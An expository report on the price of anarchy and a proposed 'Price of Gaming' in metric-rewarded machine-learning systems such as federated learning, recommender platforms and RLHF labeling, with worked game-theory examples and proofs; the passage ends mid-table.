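# The price of anarchy and the price of gaming in machine-learning systems that reward a metric

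## Rewarded metrics, equilibria and the price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is a ratio from game theory that compares the best outcome a system could reach with the outcome it reaches when every participant pursues their own interest. Computer scientists devised it in the late 1990s to study traffic on networks. Researchers have since applied it to auctions and recommendation platforms, and have applied a closely related measure to the joint training of machine-learning models.

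In the machine-learning cases, a system pays, ranks or admits participants according to a score, called the metric, because nobody can directly observe welfare. Welfare is the value the system exists to produce, as its designer or an analyst defines it. Some of what participants do to raise the metric also raises welfare. Gaming is behaviour that raises the metric without raising welfare.

### Three systems that reward a metric

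In federated learning, several parties, called clients, train one model together while keeping their data local. In each round, a server sends out the current model, each client trains it on local data and reports an update, and the server merges the updates, scores the result and hands out rewards. In *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) treat this process as a game. Their metric is whatever the server can compute from finite and possibly public test sets. Welfare is how well the model does on the population it will serve, which may include small groups that the test set barely covers. A client is gaming if it tunes its update to the public test and does nothing for that population. Each client's payoff is its reward minus deductions for computing, communication, lost privacy and sanctions, and does not include welfare.

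Systems that pay for training in roughly this way are already in use. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, trained a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with unvetted peers, whom they paid in tokens of real value. Their system, Gauntlet, estimates the model's loss (its prediction error) before and after each peer's contribution. It also checks that peers perform unique computations, presumably because a peer could otherwise copy a neighbour's update and be paid for work that adds nothing. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that pays each machine in proportion to its measured work and includes a scheme for detecting exploits. Neither system is strictly federated learning, since participants mostly contribute computing power, but the incentive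 has the same structure.

Platforms that pay creators face a similar problem. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) models creators who each choose what kind of content to make, a platform that shows every user the K most relevant items, and users who pick one. Welfare is the users' total utility. The metric can be exposure, meaning how many users choose a creator's item, or engagement, which also counts how much those users get out of it. Platforms use both, and tend to apply exposure to newer creators and engagement to established ones. The paper gives the example of a platform with many sports fans and a few travel enthusiasts. Welfare is highest if somebody covers travel, but every creator may prefer sports because the travel audience is too small to make up for the sports audience given up. A creator who switches from travel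 to sports raises their own score and lowers welfare. This counts as gaming by the definition above, although the creator deceives nobody and may make good sports videos.

The reward for labelers need not be money. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of model outputs, a program estimates their preferences from their answers, and further training pushes the model toward those estimated preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that labelers care about how the finished model behaves. The metric is the program's estimate of what people want. Welfare is the average of the labelers' true utilities, on the assumption that they represent the wider population. A labeler games the metric by answering as though they had different preferences, for instance to make the model repeat a narrative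 they favour.

*Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) surveys proposals for paying annotators by the measured value of their data. It describes LimaCost, a valuation method that scores each data point by its influence on the model's parameter updates. An annotator paid by such a score would have a reason to supply data that changes the parameters a lot, whether or not the changes improve the model.

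### Equilibrium and the two prices

How much gaming reduces welfare depends on what participants do, which is usually predicted to be a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one per participant, from which no participant gains by deviating alone. In a numerical version of the sports example, there are 90 sports fans and 10 travel enthusiasts. Each user gets a utility of 1 from content on their topic and 0 otherwise, and two creators earn in proportion to the users they serve. If both make sports content, they serve 45 users each, and neither switches to travel because that would leave them with only 10. If one makes travel content and the other sports, the travel creator gains by switching to sports, going from 10 users to 45. Both making sports content is therefore the only equilibrium, and it yields welfare of 90 where 100 was possible.

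The price of anarchy is optimal welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, here 100/90, or about 1.11.

The classic example of the price of anarchy dates from 1920, before the term existed, when the economist Arthur Pigou described two roads between the same two places. In the modern version, the wide road always takes an hour, and the narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. Since the narrow road is never slower than the wide one, everybody takes it and spends an hour. If half the drivers took the wide road instead, they would still spend an hour, but the other half would take 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes. This is the lowest possible average, because the average time in hours is x² + (1 − x), which is smallest at x = 1/2. Selfish driving therefore takes 60/45, or 4/3, times as long as it needs to, because each driver on the narrow road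 slows all the others there and has no reason to take that delay into account.

Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, proves that the worst possible price of anarchy is 4/3 on networks where the delay on each road is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic, provided that each driver is a negligible part of the flow. When individual players are large enough to affect the delays, the worst case rises to 5/2.

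Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case equilibria*, proposed the ratio as a general measure of how well a system works when agents who do not cooperate share a resource. Earlier research had compared the optimum with the best equilibrium, which assumes that something steers the agents toward it. They wanted to measure the loss from having no coordination, so they used the worst equilibrium. Their smallest case has two agents, each with one unit of traffic, and two identical links. If both agents pick a link by tossing a coin, neither can improve by favouring one link, and half the time they choose the same one. The busier link then carries 1.5 units on average, against 1 if each agent had taken a different link. The ratio is therefore 3/2, and they proved that adding more agents to two identical links never makes it worse. They originally called the measure the "coordination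 ratio". Papadimitriou introduced "price of anarchy" in 2001, which became the usual name, and Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (2009), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, the journal version, adopted it.

A game can have many equilibria, and the worst may not be representative of the rest. The price of stability is optimal welfare divided by the welfare of the best equilibrium. *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, by Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, shows that it can differ widely from the price of anarchy. Suppose n players need the same connection and can share a link that costs 1 or a link that costs n, with the users of a link splitting its cost equally. If everyone uses the expensive link, each pays 1. A player who moved alone to the cheap link would also pay 1, so nobody gains by moving, and the group pays n times the optimal cost. Everyone using the cheap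 link is also an equilibrium, and it is optimal. The price of anarchy is therefore n and the price of stability is 1. A protocol that merely proposed the cheap link to everyone would fix the problem, since no player would want to leave it.

Another of their examples shows that proposals don't always work. Each of n players can join a shared path that costs slightly more than 1, or use a private one, which costs player i 1/i. Total cost is lowest when all of them share. But player n's share is then slightly more than 1/n, so player n switches to the private path. That raises the others' shares, so player n − 1 leaves too, and so on until nobody shares the path. The only equilibrium costs 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n in total. When even the best equilibrium is bad, a designer has to change the payment rules.

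Both prices require an equilibrium, which may not exist. Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian (2026), in *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies*, study online advertisers who each scale all their bids by a single multiplier, and find that a stable pair of multipliers may not exist even with two bidders and two items. An equilibrium may also fail to exist among creators on a platform, because a small change in content can remove an item from a user's list and abruptly change the creator's earnings. Yao and colleagues therefore use a looser notion, the coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a joint distribution of play against which no participant gains by switching to one fixed action. It suits participants who learn by trial and error, because their average play approaches the set of these equilibria if each does about as well in the long run as the best single fixed action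 would have done. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so a welfare guarantee for the whole set also applies to Nash equilibria.

### Which way up the ratio is

From here on, the price of anarchy means optimal welfare divided by equilibrium welfare. It is at least 1, and larger values are worse. The share of welfare lost is 1 minus the reciprocal, so a value of 4/3 means that a quarter of the possible welfare is lost, and a value of 2 means that half is.

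Authors differ on which way round they write the ratio, so it is easy to misread a good result as a bad one. Kleine Buening and colleagues divide the welfare a trained model achieves by the optimum, so their ratio is at most 1 and larger is better; their 1/4 corresponds to 4 in this report. Yao and colleagues put the optimum on top in their formal definition but describe the ratio the other way round in their introduction. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues write one result both ways. Where an equilibrium exists in their auctions, the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both e/(e − 1), about 1.58, so every equilibrium recovers at least 1 − 1/e of the optimal welfare, about 63 per cent. Routing researchers measure delay, where less is better, so they put the equilibrium on top and the optimum below, as in Pigou's 60/45, and the ratio is still 1 or more.

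### The two-effort example

A small model shows how to express the effect of gaming as a ratio. One client in a federated-learning system puts effort a into real work and effort g into gaming, at a total cost to itself of (a² + g²)/2. The metric is a + kg, where k is the amount that a unit of gaming adds to the score. Gaming adds nothing at k = 0 and as much as real work at k = 1. The server pays the client r for each point of the metric. Welfare is the value of the real work minus the cost of all the effort, or a − (a² + g²)/2. It excludes pay because pay is a transfer from the server to the client.

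Economists call this family of models the multitasking principal-agent problem. *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (2024) gives the general form, in which an agent chooses several efforts at a private cost and a principal who cannot observe them pays in proportion to noisy signals. The best-known finding, from Holmström and Milgrom (1991) as summarized in *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (2018), is that strong incentives on tasks that produce precise data can stop the agent from completing tasks that produce noisy data. *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2018) is closer to the present case. It represents effort as an arrow whose length is the amount of effort and whose angle determines how much the effort adds to the proxy and how much to the goal.

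The client picks a and g to maximise r(a + kg) − (a² + g²)/2. At the margin, real work adds r to this payoff and subtracts a, so the client works until a = r. Gaming adds rk and subtracts g, so the client games until g = rk. Drawn as an arrow, the client's effort points along (1, k), the direction in which the metric rises fastest, but only real work, along (1, 0), adds value.

Take r = 1. This is the natural rate for a designer who has not thought about gaming, since it hands the client the full value of each unit of real work. The standard model of linear pay agrees. As *Scalable Principal-Agent Contract Design via Gradient-Based Optimization* (2025) restates it, the best rate is 1/(1 + ρcσ²), where ρ is the agent's aversion to risk, c scales the cost of effort and σ² is the noise in the output. For an agent indifferent to risk, that is 1. (Once gaming is possible, a somewhat lower rate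 does better.) With k = 0.5 the outcome is this:

| At r = 1 | Client cannot game | Client can game, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real effort a | 1 | 1 |
| Gaming effort g | 0 | 0.5 |
| Metric, and so pay | 1 | 1.25 |
| Cost of effort | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Client's payoff | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Server's payoff (a minus pay) | 0 | −0.25 |
| Welfare | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The left-hand column is also the best possible outcome, because a − a²/2 peaks at a = 1. So the ratio is 0.5/0.375 = 4/3 and a quarter of the welfare is lost, a share that Kim and colleagues would call the Price of Gaming. Meanwhile the metric rises by a quarter, so a server that tracked only the metric would record an improvement in the client. The client is better off by 0.125 and the server worse off by 0.25, and the net loss of 0.125 is the effort that went into gaming.

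For other values of k, welfare at r = 1 is (1 − k²)/2 and the ratio is 1/(1 − k²). The ratio matches Pigou's 4/3 only because k was set to 0.5. The loss is 1 per cent at k = 0.1 and 81 per cent at k = 0.9. At k = 1, welfare is zero and the ratio is infinite.

Real effort is the same in both columns because the cost formula treats real work and gaming as separate, so the client adds gaming without working less. That is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that both drew on the same limited hours, at a cost of (a + g)²/2. With k below 1, an hour of real work always earns more than an hour of gaming, so the client would not game and the ratio would be 1. With k above 1, the client would only game. Whether there is a loss, and how large it is, depends on a cost curve that a server can't normally observe.

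The example so far involves no anarchy, because a single client faces a decision problem and its "equilibrium" is just the action it prefers. A hundred clients who each earn r per point of their own metric face a hundred copies of the same problem. They are in a game only if they compete with each other or share an output.

Clients become rivals if, for example, two of them split a fixed pot in proportion to their metrics. A client's marginal reward per point is then the pot times the other client's metric, divided by the square of the two metrics' sum, so the best amount of work or gaming for each client depends on what the other does. The two creators competing for the same sports fans were in that position.

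Shared output can lower welfare in a different way, with no metric, pay or gaming involved. Suppose two clients build a model worth a₁ + a₂ and each receives half of that value. Each client bears the whole cost of its own work but keeps only half the benefit, so it stops at a = 1/2. Welfare per client is 1/2 − 1/8 = 0.375 against a possible 0.5, so the price of anarchy is again 4/3. With n clients it is n²/(2n − 1), which is about 5.3 for ten clients. An operator who knows only that the ratio is 4/3 therefore can't tell whether clients are gaming the metric or free-riding on each other's work.

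## How a welfare guarantee is proved and what it requires of rewards

Each ratio so far came from computing the equilibrium and the optimum and dividing one by the other. This is practical for two roads or two creators, but an operator with hundreds of clients whose costs are private can compute neither. Game theorists therefore prove guarantees, which are upper limits on the price of anarchy that hold for every game in some class. Proving one does not require finding any equilibrium. Whether a guarantee applies to a system that rewards a metric depends mostly on how rewards relate to welfare, and gaming changes that relation.

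### Smooth games

Suppose players have settled on an outcome s when a better outcome o was possible. Many proofs start with the cost each player would have if that player alone switched to their part in o. Roughgarden (2015) turned this into a general method in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*.

Write Cᵢ(s) for player i's cost in outcome s, C(s) for the total cost, and (oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) for the outcome after player i alone has switched. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth, with λ above 0 and μ below 1, if every two outcomes s and o satisfy

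Σᵢ Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(o) + μ·C(s).

The left side adds up the cost each player would face after switching alone. If λ and μ are small, the others' choices can do only limited harm to a player who plays their part in o.

Now let s be a Nash equilibrium and o the optimum. The proof takes three lines:

1. C(s) = Σᵢ Cᵢ(s), because total cost is the sum of the players' costs.
2. Σᵢ Cᵢ(s) ≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ), because no player can lower their cost by switching alone.
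3. Σᵢ Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ·C(o) + μ·C(s), because the game is smooth.

Combining these gives C(s) ≤ λ·C(o) + μ·C(s). Subtracting μ·C(s) from both sides and dividing by 1 − μ gives C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) × C(o), so the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ).

The 5/2 that Sakos gives for large players on road networks follows from this method. Suppose a road with x users costs each of them ax + b, and that y players use it in the optimum and z in the equilibrium. If one of the y players switches to this road while the others stay put, it has at most z + 1 users. The switches therefore add at most y(a(z + 1) + b) to the left side for this road. Roughgarden then uses an inequality from Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z² for all whole numbers y, z ≥ 0. The road therefore contributes at most 5/3 of its total cost in the optimum plus 1/3 of its total cost in the equilibrium. Summing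 over the roads gives λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, so the bound λ/(1 − μ) is (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2.

No better limit is possible for these games. Suppose three players each own two machines, G and H, and a machine takes as many minutes as it has users. A player can run a job on their own G and H, or on the next player's G and both of the other players' H machines. If all three use other people's machines, each G has one user and each H has two, so a job costs 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 minutes. A player who switched back alone would find two users on their G and three on their H, counting themselves, which also makes 5. Nobody gains by switching, yet if everyone stayed at home each job would take 2 minutes. (Worst cases like this one are fragile, an objection that Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, press against the whole approach.)

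### Players who are still learning

The proof uses the equilibrium condition only to show that no player i gains by switching to oᵢ. This also holds on average in a coarse correlated equilibrium, because oᵢ is a fixed action that does not depend on the other players' current actions. The smoothness inequality holds for every outcome, whether or not it is an equilibrium. The three lines of the proof therefore remain true when each cost is replaced by its average over the joint distribution of play, so expected cost is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum.

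The same reasoning covers repeated play. A player's regret is the average amount per round by which the best single fixed action would have beaten what the player actually did. Roughgarden's argument bounds the average total cost by

λ/(1 − μ) × C(o) + (the players' regrets added together)/(1 − μ).

Many standard learning algorithms drive regret towards zero, which leaves only the first term. This holds whichever of these algorithms each player uses, even if their play never converges.

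Other kinds of proof do not extend in this way. On parallel links where each link's cost is a constant plus a multiple of its load, the price of anarchy is 4/3 for pure equilibria, in which nobody randomises. But in Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's smallest case, where two agents choose links by tossing coins, the ratio is 3/2, whether one measures the cost of the busier link or the total cost, so no smoothness argument could have proved the 4/3 bound. A designer therefore needs to know which kind of equilibrium a welfare guarantee covers.

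### Valid utility games

When participants earn payoffs, the inequality reverses. The payoffs after the separate switches must add up to at least λ·W(o) − μ·W(s), where W is welfare. Optimal welfare is then at most (1 + μ)/λ times equilibrium welfare. *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies* (Vetta, 2002) introduced the class of games most relevant to rewarded metrics. In that class λ = μ = 1, so optimal welfare is at most twice equilibrium welfare.

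In a valid utility game, each player picks items from a common set, which might be sites to build on, tasks to do or topics to cover. Welfare depends only on which items somebody has picked. It must have diminishing returns, or be *submodular*: an item adds no more to a large collection than it would add to any part of that collection. A second hospital's chest X-rays, for instance, usually improve a shared model less than the first hospital's did. For the limit of 2, extra items must also never lower welfare. There are two conditions on pay:

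- **Floor:** each player earns at least their marginal contribution, meaning welfare with the player's action minus welfare without it.
- **Ceiling:** the players' total earnings do not exceed welfare.

The sports and travel creators meet both conditions. When both make sports content, either could leave without any fan losing out, so each one's marginal contribution is zero. Each earns 45, which is above the floor. Together they earn 90, which equals welfare. The ratio of 1.11 is well within the limit.

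To derive the limit, let s again be an equilibrium and o the optimum:

1. W(s) is at least total pay at s, by the ceiling.
2. Total pay at s is at least the sum of what each player would earn by switching alone to oᵢ, because s is an equilibrium.
3. That sum is at least the sum of the marginal contributions of the switches, by the floor.
4. The marginal contributions add up to at least W(s and o together) − W(s), by diminishing returns.
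5. W(s and o together) − W(s) is at least W(o) − W(s), because extra items never lower welfare.

So W(s) ≥ W(o) − W(s), which means that W(o) is at most twice W(s).

If we add the players' optimal actions one at a time to everything they do in s, the total gain is W(s and o together) − W(s). Each action is added to all of s and the earlier additions. When player i switches alone, oᵢ is added only to what the others do in s. Because of diminishing returns, oᵢ adds at least as much to this smaller set.

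The floor gives someone a reason to supply missing value. The ceiling keeps players from earning so much in a poor outcome that they have no reason to leave it.

### Two clients and two tasks

The most direct way to satisfy the floor is to set each participant's reward equal to their marginal contribution. With diminishing returns, this rule also satisfies the ceiling. If participants arrived one at a time, the welfare each added on arrival would sum to no more than the total. A participant's marginal contribution, measured with everyone else already present, is never larger than what they added on arrival, so the rewards also sum to no more than the total. Piliouras and colleagues point out that researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning use this rule under the name Wonderful Life Utility.

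The rule can still lose half the possible welfare. Suppose client 1 can do task A or task B, each worth 1, and client 2 can do only task A or nothing. Doing a task twice adds nothing.

| Client 1 | Client 2 | Welfare | Pay to client 1 | Pay to client 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | idle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | idle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | A | 2 | 1 | 1 |

When client 1 does A and client 2 is idle, neither gains by switching, because client 1 would earn the same from B and client 2 would earn nothing by repeating A. This is therefore an equilibrium worth 1, although 2 is possible. Client 1 doing B and client 2 doing A is also an equilibrium, and it is worth 2, so the price of stability is 1.

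The loss can occur even when client 1 isn't indifferent between the tasks. If B were worth 0.9, client 1 would strictly prefer A, and the ratio would still be 1.9. The loss can also occur when players aren't selfish. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) shows that the limit for valid utility games stays at exactly 2 however much weight players give to total welfare alongside their own payoff. In the example, neither client can raise welfare by moving alone, so even two complete altruists could get stuck unless somebody told client 1 to do B.

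The guarantee also holds in some less simple settings. Where work is costly and the payer has a fixed budget, *Compensation Design* (2026) proves a limit of (2 − c)/(1 − c) for pay by marginal contribution, where c is the largest individual cost as a share of the budget. If c is 10 per cent, the limit is 2.11. Roughgarden's limit for imprecise play follows the same formula, so it is also 2.11 when participants settle for payoffs 10 per cent below the best they could get.

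Welfare losses can be larger when participants have private information. *The power of mediators* (2025) compares welfare at equilibrium with what a planner could achieve by knowing everything the participants know. For valid utility games, the ratio of the planner's welfare to equilibrium welfare is at most about 3.2 if the participants' private information is independent. If it is correlated, the worst-case ratio grows with the square root of the number of participants. That is a concern for federated learning, because clients who draw on similar populations are likely to hold correlated information about what their data is worth.

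Diminishing returns are harder to do without. Suppose two clients' updates are worth 1 together and nothing separately. If each client is rewarded for its marginal contribution, both staying idle is an equilibrium, since a client that worked alone would add nothing. Welfare is then zero, so the price of anarchy is infinite. The clients would escape this equilibrium if they could agree to start work together. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2013) proves a similar result for games where welfare is the sum of payoffs and each player earns at least their marginal contribution. Without diminishing returns, the price of anarchy in these games can be as high as the number of players, but it is at most 2 if one counts only equilibria from which no group gains by moving together.

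### When pay follows a gamed metric

A server that pays by a metric can break both conditions on pay. If the test set misses part of what a client contributes, the client may earn less than the floor. If clients can pad their scores, total pay may exceed the ceiling.

A small extension of Vetta's argument, worked out here and not taken from a published theorem, shows what this does to the guarantee. Suppose each client earns at least β times its marginal contribution, and total pay is at most γ times welfare. Welfare still has diminishing returns and never falls when clients add work. The same steps then give

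γ·W(s) ≥ total pay at s ≥ total pay from the separate switches ≥ β·(W(o) − W(s)).

Collecting the W(s) terms gives (γ + β)·W(s) ≥ β·W(o), so the price of anarchy is at most 1 + γ/β. For underpayment alone, Bachrach and colleagues give a bound of the same form, 1 + 1/β, for equilibria in which no group can gain by changing strategies together.

Doubling everyone's pay doubles both β and γ and leaves the limit unchanged. We should expect this, because participants who care only about pay would make the same choices as before.

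| | β | γ | Limit on the price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay meets the floor and the ceiling | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gaming inflates total pay by half | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| The metric misses half of some contributions | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Both | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

With both faults, the welfare that an operator can count on falls from a half of the optimum to a quarter.

The two-task example can be altered to reach the limit of 4. Task B is now worth 3, perhaps because it helps a small group of patients, but the test set measures only half of that value, so client 1 earns 1.5 for it. Task A is still worth 1, but client 1 can also earn 1.5 for A by tuning its update to the test. Client 1 then gains nothing by switching from A to B, and client 2 still earns nothing by repeating A, so client 1 on A with client 2 idle is an equilibrium worth 1. The optimum, with client 1 on B and client 2 on A, is worth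 4. Without the tuning, client 1 would earn only 1 for A and would choose B. The half point of padding therefore lowers welfare by 3 points, because it draws client 1 away from work that the metric undervalues.

The 1 in 1 + γ/β allows for clients duplicating each other's work. If their work never overlaps, the marginal contributions of the switches add up to W(o), and the limit is γ/β. The two-effort example has only one client, so the limit γ/β applies, with the client's payoff after effort costs in place of pay. That payoff is never below welfare, so β = 1. At the equilibrium with k = 0.5, the payoff is 0.625 and welfare is 0.375, so γ and the limit are both 5/3, while the actual ratio is 4/3. As k approaches 1, γ grows without bound, and the guarantee disappears. In general, no finite γ exists if clients can settle into an outcome where they earn pay and produce nothing of value.

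A server that evaluates each client in isolation can exceed the ceiling even if nobody pads a score. Suppose each of n clients can do either a shared task worth 1 or a separate task of its own worth 0.99, and earns the full value of whatever it does. All of them choose the shared task because it pays more. Its value counts only once, so welfare is 1, while total pay is n and the optimum is nearly n. *Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints* (2022) proves that if nobody's pay in a group can depend on what the others in the group do, the worst-case price of anarchy is at least the size of the group, whatever the pay rule. To pay by marginal contribution, a server has to know what everybody else contributed, but clients join federated learning to keep their data to themselves.

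An operator who sees only the metric cannot measure β or γ, because both compare pay with welfare. The limit 1 + γ/β describes the worst game that fits those two numbers, so it may be loose for a narrower class of games. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) gives exact methods for congestion-type games in which total pay differs from welfare, and uses them to compute the incentives with the best worst case.

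### Two models of generative AI

The price of anarchy is at most 2 in one recent model of markets with generative AI and unbounded in another.

Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, studies producers who all use AI tools to make content for the same market. Each ends up making one of many types of content, and each type has a value. A lone producer of a type gets all of its value. Producers who make the same type split its value equally, or get less than an equal share if competition also pushes down prices. A producer can reword the prompt or change how random the tool's output is, but in the model, rewording never changes how the tool ranks the types, so producers who use the same tool tend to make similar content.

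Suppose two producers can each make one of two types, worth 3 and 2. Welfare is the total value of the types that at least one producer makes. In the symmetric equilibrium, each producer makes the better type with probability 4/5, and expected welfare is 3.6. If both lowered that probability to 3/5, expected welfare would be 3.8. The most that the tool's ranking allows is 4, when one producer always makes the better type and the other makes each type half the time. The ratio of this maximum to equilibrium welfare is 4/3.6, or about 1.11. Raghavan proves that equilibria are never more diverse than is best for welfare.

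The limit of 2 holds because this is a valid utility game. A second producer of the same type adds nothing, so returns diminish. That producer still earns something, and one who makes a type nobody else makes earns its full value, so the floor holds. The shares of a type never add up to more than its value, so the ceiling holds. Raghavan also covers markets where extra copies still add some value, and both conditions hold there too. The limit is tight, since the ratio approaches 2 in a sequence of constructed cases.

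Raghavan then had six small open language models play Scattergories, a word game in which players must name, say, a fish beginning with S. Players who gave the same valid answer split the point. Each player could choose only the model's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, and the simulations used 2,000 sampled answers for each model, temperature and question. Splitting points satisfies the floor and the ceiling whatever answers the models give, so only sampling error could have pushed the ratio of optimal to equilibrium welfare above 2. The simulations were informative about the typical loss, which was much smaller than that worst case, with equilibrium welfare not far below the optimum.

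The experiment also shows that, even without gaming, choosing a tool by its solo accuracy can mean picking the one that does worse in a crowded market. Playing alone, Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92 per cent of the time and Phi-3.5 only 68 per cent. With more players, Phi-3.5 did better because it had more distinct valid answers to draw on.

*Braess's Paradox of Generative AI* (Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2024) models a single AI provider and a human question-and-answer forum like Stack Overflow. In each round, users choose between the two. The AI's answers get worse as its training data ages, and the forum gets worse as people leave it. The provider earns a fixed amount per user per round and decides when to pay for retraining. Welfare is the value users get from both services.

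The numbers from their running example illustrate their proof that the price of anarchy is unbounded. The AI is worth 3 to a user just after training, and its value halves every round. The forum is worth 1 if everybody uses it and 0 if nobody does. Suppose everybody starts with the AI and always goes to whichever service was better in the previous round. The empty forum is worth 0 and the AI is always worth more, so nobody ever leaves. The provider therefore has no reason to retrain after the first round. Over 20 rounds, each user gets 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, or about 6. Retraining every round would have given each user 60, so the ratio is about 10. Over 40 rounds it is about 20, and it keeps rising with the number of rounds.

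Users would have got 20 from the forum alone. Taitler and Ben-Porat named the paper after the traffic paradox in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer, because introducing a better service here leaves everyone worse off. This does not happen in every version of the model. In their running example, users respond less sharply to quality, and the provider has to retrain in 7 of the 20 rounds to keep them. Users then do better than with the forum alone.

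The two models differ in whether they assume that pay is tied to marginal contribution. In Raghavan's model, a producer collects the value of a type that nobody else supplies. Taitler and Ben-Porat's provider earns its revenue from traffic, which in the extreme case is the same whether users get 6 or 60. Changing the price per user does not help. At 3 per user per round, the provider takes in 60 when welfare is only 6, ten times the ceiling. At 0.3, it takes in 6 and respects the ceiling, but retraining every round would then earn it only 6 before costs, far below the floor, even though users would be 40 better off than with the forum alone.

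The model also violates the assumption that extra activity never lowers welfare, since the provider's arrival can reduce users' welfare from 20 to 6. But if the provider earned exactly what it added to users' welfare, it would retrain in every round where retraining added more than it cost, and it would not choose the outcome worth 6. Taitler and Ben-Porat consider a remedy that doesn't change how the provider earns revenue, in which a regulator limits the number of rounds between trainings. They derive how short the gap must be for users to do at least as well as with the forum alone, even if the regulator cannot see how many people use each service.

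## The Price of Gaming and the claims made for it

The price of anarchy measures all the welfare lost at an equilibrium, whatever the cause. Kim and colleagues propose the Price of Gaming, a measure for federated learning that covers only the loss from gaming. They also define a Price of Cooperation, an index of how easily clients can game a metric, and two thresholds for sanctions. Several of their propositions connecting these quantities do not hold as stated, although a weaker but still useful claim usually does.

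### Policies, metrics and welfare

In this framework, the rules of a federated-learning system form a *policy* with four parts:

- **Evaluation** turns the clients' updates into scores.
- **Disclosure** determines which scores each client sees, how precisely and how soon.
- **Reward** pays clients according to the disclosed scores and the record of past rounds.
- **Audit** picks a limited number of clients to inspect and sets the penalties. It can draw on everything the server has observed, including scores it keeps private.

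Changing any part creates a different game, so the same clients with the same data may settle into a different equilibrium.

Each combination of strategies σ produces a metric M(σ) and a level of welfare W(σ). Suppose client i alone changes strategy, and write ΔM and ΔW for the resulting changes. The switch is a *gaming deviation* if

ΔM > 0 and ΔW ≤ 0.

In the two-effort example, the metric is a + kg and welfare is a − (a² + g²)/2, so a client that adds gaming effort g and changes nothing else makes a gaming deviation. But the definition also includes some honest work. Suppose a client does the ideal amount of real work, a = 1, and no gaming. If it raises a to 1.2, the metric rises by 0.2, but welfare falls from 0.5 to 0.48 because a²/2 rises by 0.22. This counts as gaming even though the client has only trained harder. More generally, when no client can raise welfare by acting alone, any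 change a client makes that raises the metric counts as gaming.

### The Price of Gaming and its benchmark

The Price of Gaming compares the aligned benchmark, which is the welfare clients reach when they are restricted to actions that are not gaming, with welfare at an equilibrium where they may choose any action.

Price of Gaming = (W(aligned) − W(gaming)) / W(aligned)

If there are several gaming equilibria, the worst-case version uses the one with the lowest welfare.

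The formula resembles 1 − 1/(price of anarchy), the share of optimal welfare lost at the worst equilibrium. The two are equal only if the aligned benchmark is the true optimum and the gaming equilibrium is the worst one. Otherwise, if welfare at the worst equilibrium is positive, the Price of Gaming is smaller, because a lower benchmark or a better equilibrium reduces the share of welfare lost.

Total welfare can be highest when one player defects, as in a game from *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures. Two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 10 and the other earns nothing. The only equilibrium is for both to defect, which gives a total of 2. The optimum is 10, with one player defecting, so the price of anarchy is 5 and the players lose four fifths of the possible welfare. Comparing the equilibrium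 with mutual cooperation, which gives a total of 6, would understate the loss as two thirds.

Kim and colleagues describe the aligned benchmark as the best outcome achievable under the policy when clients cannot game. This could mean either the best combination of non-gaming actions, whether or not clients would choose it, or what honest clients would do given how the policy rewards them. In the two-effort example, the two readings give the same benchmark only at a pay rate of r = 1, where an honest client does the ideal amount of work.

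Take honest play first. An honest client works until a = r, which yields welfare of r − r²/2. A client that can game also chooses g = rk, and welfare drops by the cost of that effort, r²k²/2. Dividing the drop by honest welfare gives

Price of Gaming = rk² / (2 − r).

At k = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the formula gives 1.3 per cent. Yet the client does only a tenth of the ideal amount of work, and welfare is 0.094 out of a possible 0.5, a loss of 81 per cent. The formula's value shrinks towards zero as r does, so an operator who minimised only this number would pay clients almost nothing, which would remove their reason to work as well as their reason to game.

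With the best non-gaming profile as the benchmark, W(aligned) is 0.5 at every pay rate, and the Price of Gaming becomes 1 − 2r + r²(1 + k²). This equals 1 − 1/(price of anarchy) because the example has only one equilibrium. The Price of Gaming is lowest at r = 1/(1 + k²), which is 0.8 when k = 0.5.

| Pay rate r (k = 0.5) | Welfare with gaming | Welfare if clients are honest | Price of Gaming against honest play | Price of Gaming against the best non-gaming profile |
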